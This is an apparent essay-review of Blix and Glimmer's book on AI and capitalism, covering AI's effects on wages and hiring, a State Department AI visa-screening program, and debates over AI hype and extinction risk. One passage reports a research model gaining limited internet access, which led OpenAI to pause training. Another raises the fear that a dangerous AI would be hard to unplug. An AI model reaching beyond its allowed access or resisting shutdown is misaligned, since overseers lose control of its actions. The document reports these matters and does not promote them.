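Some freelancers have done well. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, a report by OpenAI and Upwork, found that posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as posts overall between early 2023 and early 2025. But posts that involved AI offered fixed budgets about 52% higher than other posts in the same line of work. These budgets cover whole projects, which may take longer, and both companies have an interest in reporting good news for freelancers. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reports that freelancers who do AI work earn over 40% more per hour, and that they typically had experience in their field.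 This is roughly what Blix would predict, with a few people in the machine-maker's position and many in the machinist's.

Ordinary employment looks different. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in less exposed ones. They report this as a 19% gap, since 0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81. The gap came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, and there is little sign of it in base pay so far. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

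This is awkward for Blix, because if AI let firms replace skilled workers with unskilled ones at lower pay, they should be hiring more beginners, whose wages are lower, and they are hiring fewer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the decline in occupations that depend on knowledge people can write down and teach. They also found that the employment of experienced people grew where the work depends on knowledge that comes from practice. Blix is right that knowledge is moving into the machine, but the knowledge graduates learn from textbooks has moved first.

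It is uncertain whether AI caused the gap. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates, and others blamed earlier overhiring by technology companies. The gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology firms. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before many people used AI.

In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson apply their framework for how automation affects pay to AI. When a machine takes over the expert part of a job, more people can do what remains, so pay tends to fall while the number of jobs can grow. When it takes over the simple part, what remains needs more expertise, so pay tends to rise and fewer people qualify. Blix writes as though AI always takes the expert part. The consultancy PwC sorted occupations in a similar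 way and, as SmarterArticles reports, found that advertised salaries had grown 26% since 2021 where AI takes over expert tasks and 37% where it takes over routine ones. So pay has still risen in the jobs Blix worries about, though more slowly than in the others.

The closest match to Blix's claim about wages comes from an investment firm, Apollo Global Management. Its paper *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compares 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people did with Anthropic's model Claude. It reports a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in the most exposed occupations, and no detectable effect on the number of jobs. It puts the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, and explains it as Blix would, by firms keeping the gains from AI and holding down pay.

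The details fit Blix's argument less well. The decline was 10.7% in the worst-paid quarter of occupations and 24.3% among service workers, while there was no significant effect on top earners. Blix's argument about AI is mainly about knowledge workers, and it is hard to see how a chatbot could hurt service workers' pay so much more. Low wages in America had risen unusually fast just after the pandemic, when employers were short of staff, and the end of that rise may account for part of the slowdown. The paper's results are also hard to reconcile with the payroll study, because if firms stop hiring the young, who earn least, average pay in an occupation should go up.

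Digital Applied (2026) reports that Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 employees at 7,000 Danish firms during 2023 and 2024 and found no significant change in wages or hours. Those were early years for the technology, and most Danish workers are covered by collective agreements, which make it hard for an employer to cut pay quickly. If these agreements are why wages held up, the result supports Blix's politics even though it counts against his prediction.

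Experiments on AI at work mostly measure output. Chin and colleagues summarise several in which AI improved both productivity and quality in professional writing and customer support. Among support workers, the least experienced gained most. Suppose a veteran solves three problems an hour and a novice two, and AI raises the novice to 2.6 while the veteran stays at three. The veteran's lead falls from 50% to about 15%, and a wage 50% higher becomes hard to justify. The veteran can then end up earning less, even though both workers produce at least as much as before.

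Blix and Glimmer's doubts about productivity have therefore not held up as a general claim. According to a newsletter from the AI Skeptics Reading Group, Blix has said that companies don't much care whether AI works, since they can use it to frighten people into accepting lower wages either way. Some managers may well do this, but a firm saves more with a tool that works, and in writing and customer support AI often does. Blix is still right to worry about quality on some tasks. Chin and colleagues cite a study in which AI made people less accurate on problems beyond its abilities. The argument about wages would be stronger without the doubts about productivity, because the veteran in the example loses out when the tool works well.

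### Pay and quality together

Blix's remedy starts from a failed prediction. Nineteenth-century socialists expected factories to push everyone towards the same wage, after which workers would easily unite. Instead, each round of deskilling created a group of better-paid people who designed or ran the new tools. Blix suggests it is useful to think of the middle class as people who earn extra because their work helps make other people's work cheaper. Now that AI threatens this advantage, he thinks the left can win them over, and he fears that the right will if the left doesn't.

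AI threatens both the pay of professionals and the quality of their work, and Blix wants them to defend the two together. He doesn't expect socialism to draw doctors or lawyers into organising, but they take pride in their work, and many teachers have given up higher pay for work they find meaningful. He proposes using existing organisations such as bar associations, which control standards among lawyers and could take on some of the work of a union.

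This suits lawyers better than translators. A bar association has power because lawyers need a licence to practise, but in most places anyone can call themselves a translator. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* sees a chance for unions at the agencies that stand between translators and clients, where contracts decide who owns the translations. A freelancer on Upwork competes with strangers worldwide and has no agency to bargain with. Payroll evidence suggests that the experienced employees Blix hopes to recruit have not lost much yet.

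In February 2025, a month before the book came out, Blix and Glimmer addressed programmers in a Jacobin article, *Tech Workers Can Still Fight Silicon Valley's Overlords*. It opens with the technology billionaires who sat close to Donald Trump at his inauguration, and argues that the people who work for them can still bring Silicon Valley to a halt. That power depends on workers being hard to replace. PwC puts software developers among the occupations where AI is taking over the expert tasks, so if Blix and Glimmer are right about deskilling, programmers will soon lose that power.

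The reader who criticised the book's treatment of Hinton also complains that it proposes nothing specific to AI. This reader found only one piece of concrete advice, to build labour's power, which the left should have been doing anyway. The reader suspects that more detailed proposals would have brought Blix and Glimmer embarrassingly close to people who warn of extinction and want strict regulation or a halt to research.

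The complaint is mostly fair. Blix and Glimmer do mention in their introduction that Hollywood writers and actors went on strike in 2023 and won contracts with specific rules about AI. Studios may not use it to replace writers, and they must get an actor's consent and pay fairly to simulate the actor's face or voice. Workers won these rules by the method the book recommends, but the rules protect people who share an employer and can stop work together. A freelance translator has neither advantage, so something like the shared ownership of data that Cullen and colleagues describe would probably need a law, and Blix and Glimmer don't propose one.

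## The visa-screening program: how Blix differs from other critics, and what reviewers said

An employer who wants to cut wages saves more with a tool that works, but Blix argues that a government that wants to frighten people can do better with one that makes mistakes. In the interview with Convergence Magazine, he gives the example of the US State Department, which he says uses a language model to scan foreign students' social media posts.

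### What the government did

The program became public in March 2025, five days before the book came out. Axios' *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students* (2025) reported that officials called it "Catch and Revoke" and that it included "AI-assisted reviews" of the accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. The officials were looking for sympathy with Hamas, the Palestinian group that attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, and could cancel a visa over a post that looked "pro-Hamas". One official said it would be negligent to ignore public information that AI can now search.

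Blix is more specific than the officials, who spoke of AI without naming a language model. The digital rights group EFF wrote that the full scope of the program remained unclear.

Two lawsuits have revealed more about how the government chose whom to arrest. Two associations of academics sued in Massachusetts, where a judge heard 15 witnesses over nine days, and Stanford's student newspaper sued in California. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum of Decision* (2026) relies on the Massachusetts findings. Investigators at the Department of Homeland Security received about 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, a website that lists people it accuses of promoting hatred of the USA, Israel and Jews. The investigators normally wrote a report on everyone they reviewed, but this time there were too many names, so they limited themselves to people who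 had protested and wrote reports on fewer than 5% of the list.

The senior official in charge of the reports received no guidance on what "supporting terrorist organizations" meant. The official who drafted recommendations for Secretary of State Marco Rubio received none on antisemitism and relied on "a common understanding in our culture", although his department defines the term on its website. Agents then arrested several students and permanent residents. Officials cited protests, social media posts and opinion articles, and acknowledged that none of the reports on these people relied on violence or material support for terrorism. The Massachusetts judge found that the government had set out to chill speech. In August 2026 the California court held that the two legal provisions behind the campaign violate the Constitution when officials use them to punish protected speech.

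People compiled the Canary Mission list and analysts worked through it, so the best-documented part of the campaign didn't need a language model. Nobody has shown how much the AI reviews added.

### When mistakes help the censor

Blix says the State Department has two aims: to silence speech about Palestine and to deport people from countries that officials dislike. He imagines a model that misclassifies a post about Ukraine as one about Palestine, or flags a Trump supporter who is delighted by the American bombing of the Houthis in Yemen. The wrong person would lose a visa, but the government would still have a deportation to celebrate.

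The numbers only weakly support this part of the argument. Greene (2026) reports in *The Trump Administration Has Revoked More Than 175,000 Visas* that the State Department attributes most of these revocations to "criminal activity", above all assault, drunk driving, theft and drugs. The department gave no evidence for the cases it described. But even if every report on a protester from the list of 5,000 had led to a revocation, that would account for fewer than 250 visas, or about one in 700. An administration that mainly wanted to revoke many visas would use police records. The Trump administration has since cancelled some visas over speech, including those of people who celebrated the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk.

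Blix's argument about silence is much better. People who know exactly what they may not say find another way to say it, but when anything close to the word "Palestine" might lose them a visa, they can't tell what is safe to say and avoid the whole subject.

The program silences students only if speaking is more dangerous than keeping quiet. Suppose a post about Gaza carries a 2% chance of losing a visa, a post about Ukraine that the program might misread carries 1%, and posting nothing carries 0.1%. A cautious student will avoid both subjects, so the program's mistakes also silence the student on Ukraine, a subject the government doesn't mind. But if the program is so bad that it flags people at random, everyone faces the same 2% risk whether or not they post, and keeping quiet protects nobody. Blix seems to have the first situation in mind when he says the program works "just good enough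 for doing bad things".

Mistakes also hinder the government when an official has to act on each flag. Suppose a program checks 50,000 accounts, 500 of which contain what officials are looking for, and is right 95% of the time. It will correctly flag 475 accounts and wrongly flag 2,475 others, so about five flags in six are false. Someone has to sort through all the flags, and the investigators were already short of time with 5,000 names.

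Judges can give the government even more reason to avoid mistakes. According to AAUP's *Landmark Ruling Blocks Ideological Deportation Policy Targeting Pro-Palestine Scholars*, the court issued an order after the Massachusetts ruling that covers members of the two associations. If the government changes a member's immigration status for the worse, judges must presume that it is punishing speech unless it proves otherwise with clear and convincing evidence. A government that had to meet this standard in every case would struggle to defend many false flags, but the order covers only people who belonged to one of the associations between March and September 2025.

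Blix compares the visa program with censorship in China. He says he knows very little about Chinese censorship, but understands that it targets particular words, which people get around with euphemisms. Scholars of China have often described something closer to the visa program. In 2002 Perry Link compared the Chinese censor to an anaconda coiled in a chandelier, which rarely moves and leaves everyone below to guess what might provoke it. Link's account undermines Blix's example but supports his argument, because the censor Link describes also benefits from being unclear, and did so without AI.

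The court findings also support this view. Students couldn't predict how officials would apply undefined terms, and perfectly accurate software wouldn't have changed that. This also answers an objection that Villarreal makes to the book's treatment of police software. He expects engineers to find and fix errors in such systems under enough pressure, leaving critics who complained only about errors with no remaining objection. Blix could agree and still object to the visa program, as long as he blames the vague rule more than the faulty software.

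Some evidence of the silence he predicts comes from a lawsuit three unions have brought over the surveillance. UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) describes members who deleted their accounts and stopped expressing views even remotely related to the subjects the government dislikes. Some citizens also went quiet, to protect relatives and colleagues. Members gave up leadership positions and stayed out of union elections, which is a particular problem for Blix because his remedy is stronger unions. These are the unions' allegations, and they don't separate fear of AI from fear of arrest.

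The fear also came too early for the AI reviews to have caused much of it. The reviews had only just begun when Axios revealed the program, and the same article reported that student visa holders were already starting to avoid protests critical of Israel, because of President Trump's executive orders.

It may not fade quickly either. The Massachusetts judge ruled in September 2025 and ordered remedies the following January, and the case is now moving to a higher court (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Knight Institute Files Notice of Cross-Appeal*, 2026). The associations' lawyers say the chilling effect on campuses continues (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Knight Institute Urges Appeals Court to Uphold Ruling Invalidating Trump Policy*). Meanwhile, the government has reportedly extended its screening to foreign journalists. A conservative news outlet cited an internal memo describing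 the change, but the State Department would not confirm the details (Lewis, *US to vet social media of foreign journalists applying for visas*, 2026).

### What is wrong with "just hype"

Blix uses the visa program to argue with people he mostly agrees with. Emily Bender, who co-wrote the paper on stochastic parrots, and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con* in 2025. According to Cayden Mak, who hosted the Convergence Magazine interview, they see warnings of doom as the mirror image of hype, because both credit AI with far more power than it has. Their view is part of the hype critique, which holds that claims about AI's power, including claims of danger, mainly serve to sell it.

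Blix has "absolutely no doubt" that Bender and Hanna are right about much of this. He mentions a headline about a shocking confession by ChatGPT, which can only produce text that looks like a confession. But he worries that when critics say "hype", people hear "just hype", conclude that a program that doesn't work as advertised is harmless, and stop asking what its owner wants it for.

The same thing can happen at work. On Blix's account, a manager who buys AI may be getting what the company wanted, a reason to pay people less, whereas if AI is only a con, the manager has been fooled like everyone else.

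The visa program gives the debunkers a better case than Blix allows, because in a case like this, debunking the hype is also a way to resist the people behind it. That makes the disagreement smaller than it first looks. Officials told the press that AI would be reading students' posts, and that claim can frighten people whether or not the AI reads well. A student who learns that most of the names came from one website can judge the danger more accurately and perhaps speak more freely. In the interview, Mak similarly says that much of the hype is meant to make AI look inevitable, so it is hard to separate from the political project.

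Advertising is a poorer explanation for the warnings of extinction. It has never explained why Hinton left Google so that he could give them. It also doesn't fully explain what OpenAI did in 2026, since a company that talked about disaster only to impress customers would be expected to keep building. In August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

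Such a pause gives rivals a chance to catch up, but eleven days isn't long, and a story about a model that reached the internet is also good publicity.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

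The proposal may well be sincere. Investors can also infer from it that OpenAI expects to have superhuman products, and a limit that binds everyone would hold back OpenAI's competitors. Blix's example of the oil executive shows why even a sincere proposal has to include competitors. A limit that outsiders enforce and that reduces OpenAI's sales would be far better evidence of sincerity than the pauses or the proposal. But Altman's sincerity has no bearing on whether he is right about the danger.

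### Other accounts of doom

James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, gives a darker version of the marketing explanation in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, where he calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". He argues that executives who warn of catastrophe make themselves indispensable as the people who can prevent it. The race to build the technology then justifies any amount of spending, and their claim to special responsibility keeps the public from interfering. He thinks philanthropists helped by paying for research on extinction. He treats superintelligence itself as hypothetical and says his argument doesn't depend on whether it ever arrives.

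His main complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers. He cites an American executive order that put its strictest duties on developers of the largest models. But Trump had revoked that order in January 2025, months before the essay came out. The unions and academics were also able to sue over visa surveillance without anyone first settling the question of extinction.

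O'Sullivan's best example fits Blix's argument better than O'Sullivan's own. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman over concerns about his honesty. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them all, and within days Altman was back and three of the four directors who had removed him had left the board. O'Sullivan sees this as profit winning over a mission to save humanity. But nobody had to plan it, because workers, investors and a business partner overturned the board's decision by each following their own interests, much as Exxon's shareholders would overturn a decision by their chief executive.

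The two also explain differently why AI seems inevitable. O'Sullivan thinks executives and a compliant press create that impression. Blix thinks people were ready to believe it because they had heard for decades that there is no alternative to the market. He also argues that people have become used to trusting experts. Someone who uses a hammer knows how it works, but hardly anyone who sends email knows how the server works. With AI, even the experts say they don't fully understand it, which leaves only the machine to trust. Blix says people imagine this talking machine sounding like Margaret Thatcher or the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek.

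*Why We Fear AI* claims that AI and neoliberal theory have common origins, and Blix points out that the original paper on the perceptron, an early neural network, cites Hayek. The connection is thin, because the paper cites *The Sensory Order*, Hayek's book about how the mind perceives things, which contains little about markets.

Garrison Lovely, a journalist, took the danger more seriously in his cover story for *Jacobin*'s winter 2024 issue, for which he interviewed about three dozen people. In his account, people may have good reasons to fear extinction, and capitalism increases the danger by funding more capable and more profitable systems. He suggests that a dangerous AI would be as hard to unplug as the New York Stock Exchange, because by the time a system can threaten humanity, it will probably be the most valuable thing anyone owns.

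This is close to the position that would suit Blix best, in which profit pushes companies to build something that really is dangerous. One weakness, which Blix's argument shares, is that the Soviet Union built biological weapons and ran the reactor at Chernobyl without any shareholders. Lovely answers that a company keeps the profit from automation and leaves the risk to everyone else, while a government also has to worry about unrest. That may explain why companies lead the race to build AI, but a government that feared a rival might pursue it just as hard.

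Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans (2025), writing in *Science*, think it is a mistake to picture a large model as an intelligent agent. They compare it to markets and bureaucracies. A price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and a government form reduces a person's life to a few boxes. A language model condenses what people have written, and all three lose a lot of information. On this view, the fear of a rogue superintelligence rests on a confusion, though large models could still have enormous effects on society.

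Blix and Glimmer also say that AI resembles a bureaucracy, and the visa program fits the comparison well, since it turns whatever a student wrote into a flag on a file. Farrell and his colleagues focus mainly on what such a system does with information, while Blix asks who owns it and whom it serves. The bureaucracy comparison is harder to apply to the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which used a construction new to the experts.

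### Reviews, endorsements and interviews

Matthew Kirschenbaum reviewed Blix and Glimmer's book in the academic journal *Critical Inquiry*. An excerpt on the publisher's page calls it perhaps the first book to find "a real structural homology" between AI and capitalism, meaning that the two are built alike. Publishers select favorable lines to quote, and the comparison was not new, since Lovely's left-wing friends had already told him that capitalism was the real misaligned superintelligence.

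Villarreal's review is more mixed. He thinks Blix and Glimmer understand the technology, unlike many left-wing theorists who write about it, and that a book of this kind is "likely as good as it gets", though he means this partly as a criticism of such books. In his view, Blix and Glimmer fit AI into the familiar stories of enclosure, neoliberalism and factory discipline, and show little interest in how it might break with those stories or what it might reveal about human thought. They accuse AI of "pre-digestion of the status quo", and he thinks they do the same with left-wing theory. He would also have liked a picture of a good future with AI. He still recommends the book to readers who want to know what the left currently thinks.

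That seems about right. The visa argument shows that familiar ideas can still be useful, since it only applies an old observation about fear to a new machine. The book is least convincing where AI differs most from earlier machines, as in its treatment of Hinton.

Mandy Brown, who writes A Working Library, is more sympathetic and mostly extends the argument. She observes that when promoters say people must learn AI or be left behind, they admit that many people will be left behind. She adds that those who keep up this time will face the same test again, so everyone is eventually left behind. Blix and Glimmer discuss warehouse workers, and Brown adds the example of a doctor whose employer measures performance by the change in patients' blood pressure. Her notes help explain why the book appeals to professionals, but she doesn't test its claims.

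The other praise consists of endorsements, which Blix's own page for *Why We Fear AI* quotes from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, the media scholar Nick Couldry and Jathan Sadowski, who writes about the political economy of technology. Sadowski also co-hosts *This Machine Kills*, one of the podcasts that interviewed Blix.

Blix has used these interviews to discuss events that came too late for the book, including the visa program. Liberal Currents' *Half the Answer #11* (May 2025) lists references on the systems Israel used to choose bombing targets in Gaza and on reports that Elon Musk's government efficiency team used AI to watch federal workers. In the Convergence Magazine interview, from that summer, he gives his fullest discussion of "just hype" and suggests that lawyers organise through the bar.

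The AI Skeptics Reading Group invited Blix to a live conversation in April 2026. The group's newsletter writer recommended two earlier podcast episodes, "AI is the Demon God of Capital" from *This Machine Kills* and "Deskill" from Mél Hogan's *The Data Fix*. After listening to both again, the writer was struck by how sharply Blix insisted that AI is a weapon of class warfare from above. On *The Data Fix*, Blix said that companies don't much care whether AI works, applying something like the visa argument to wages. The writer also recalled Blix describing a cheap AI product as 70% as good as the original, a little worse than he described it in the Convergence interview.
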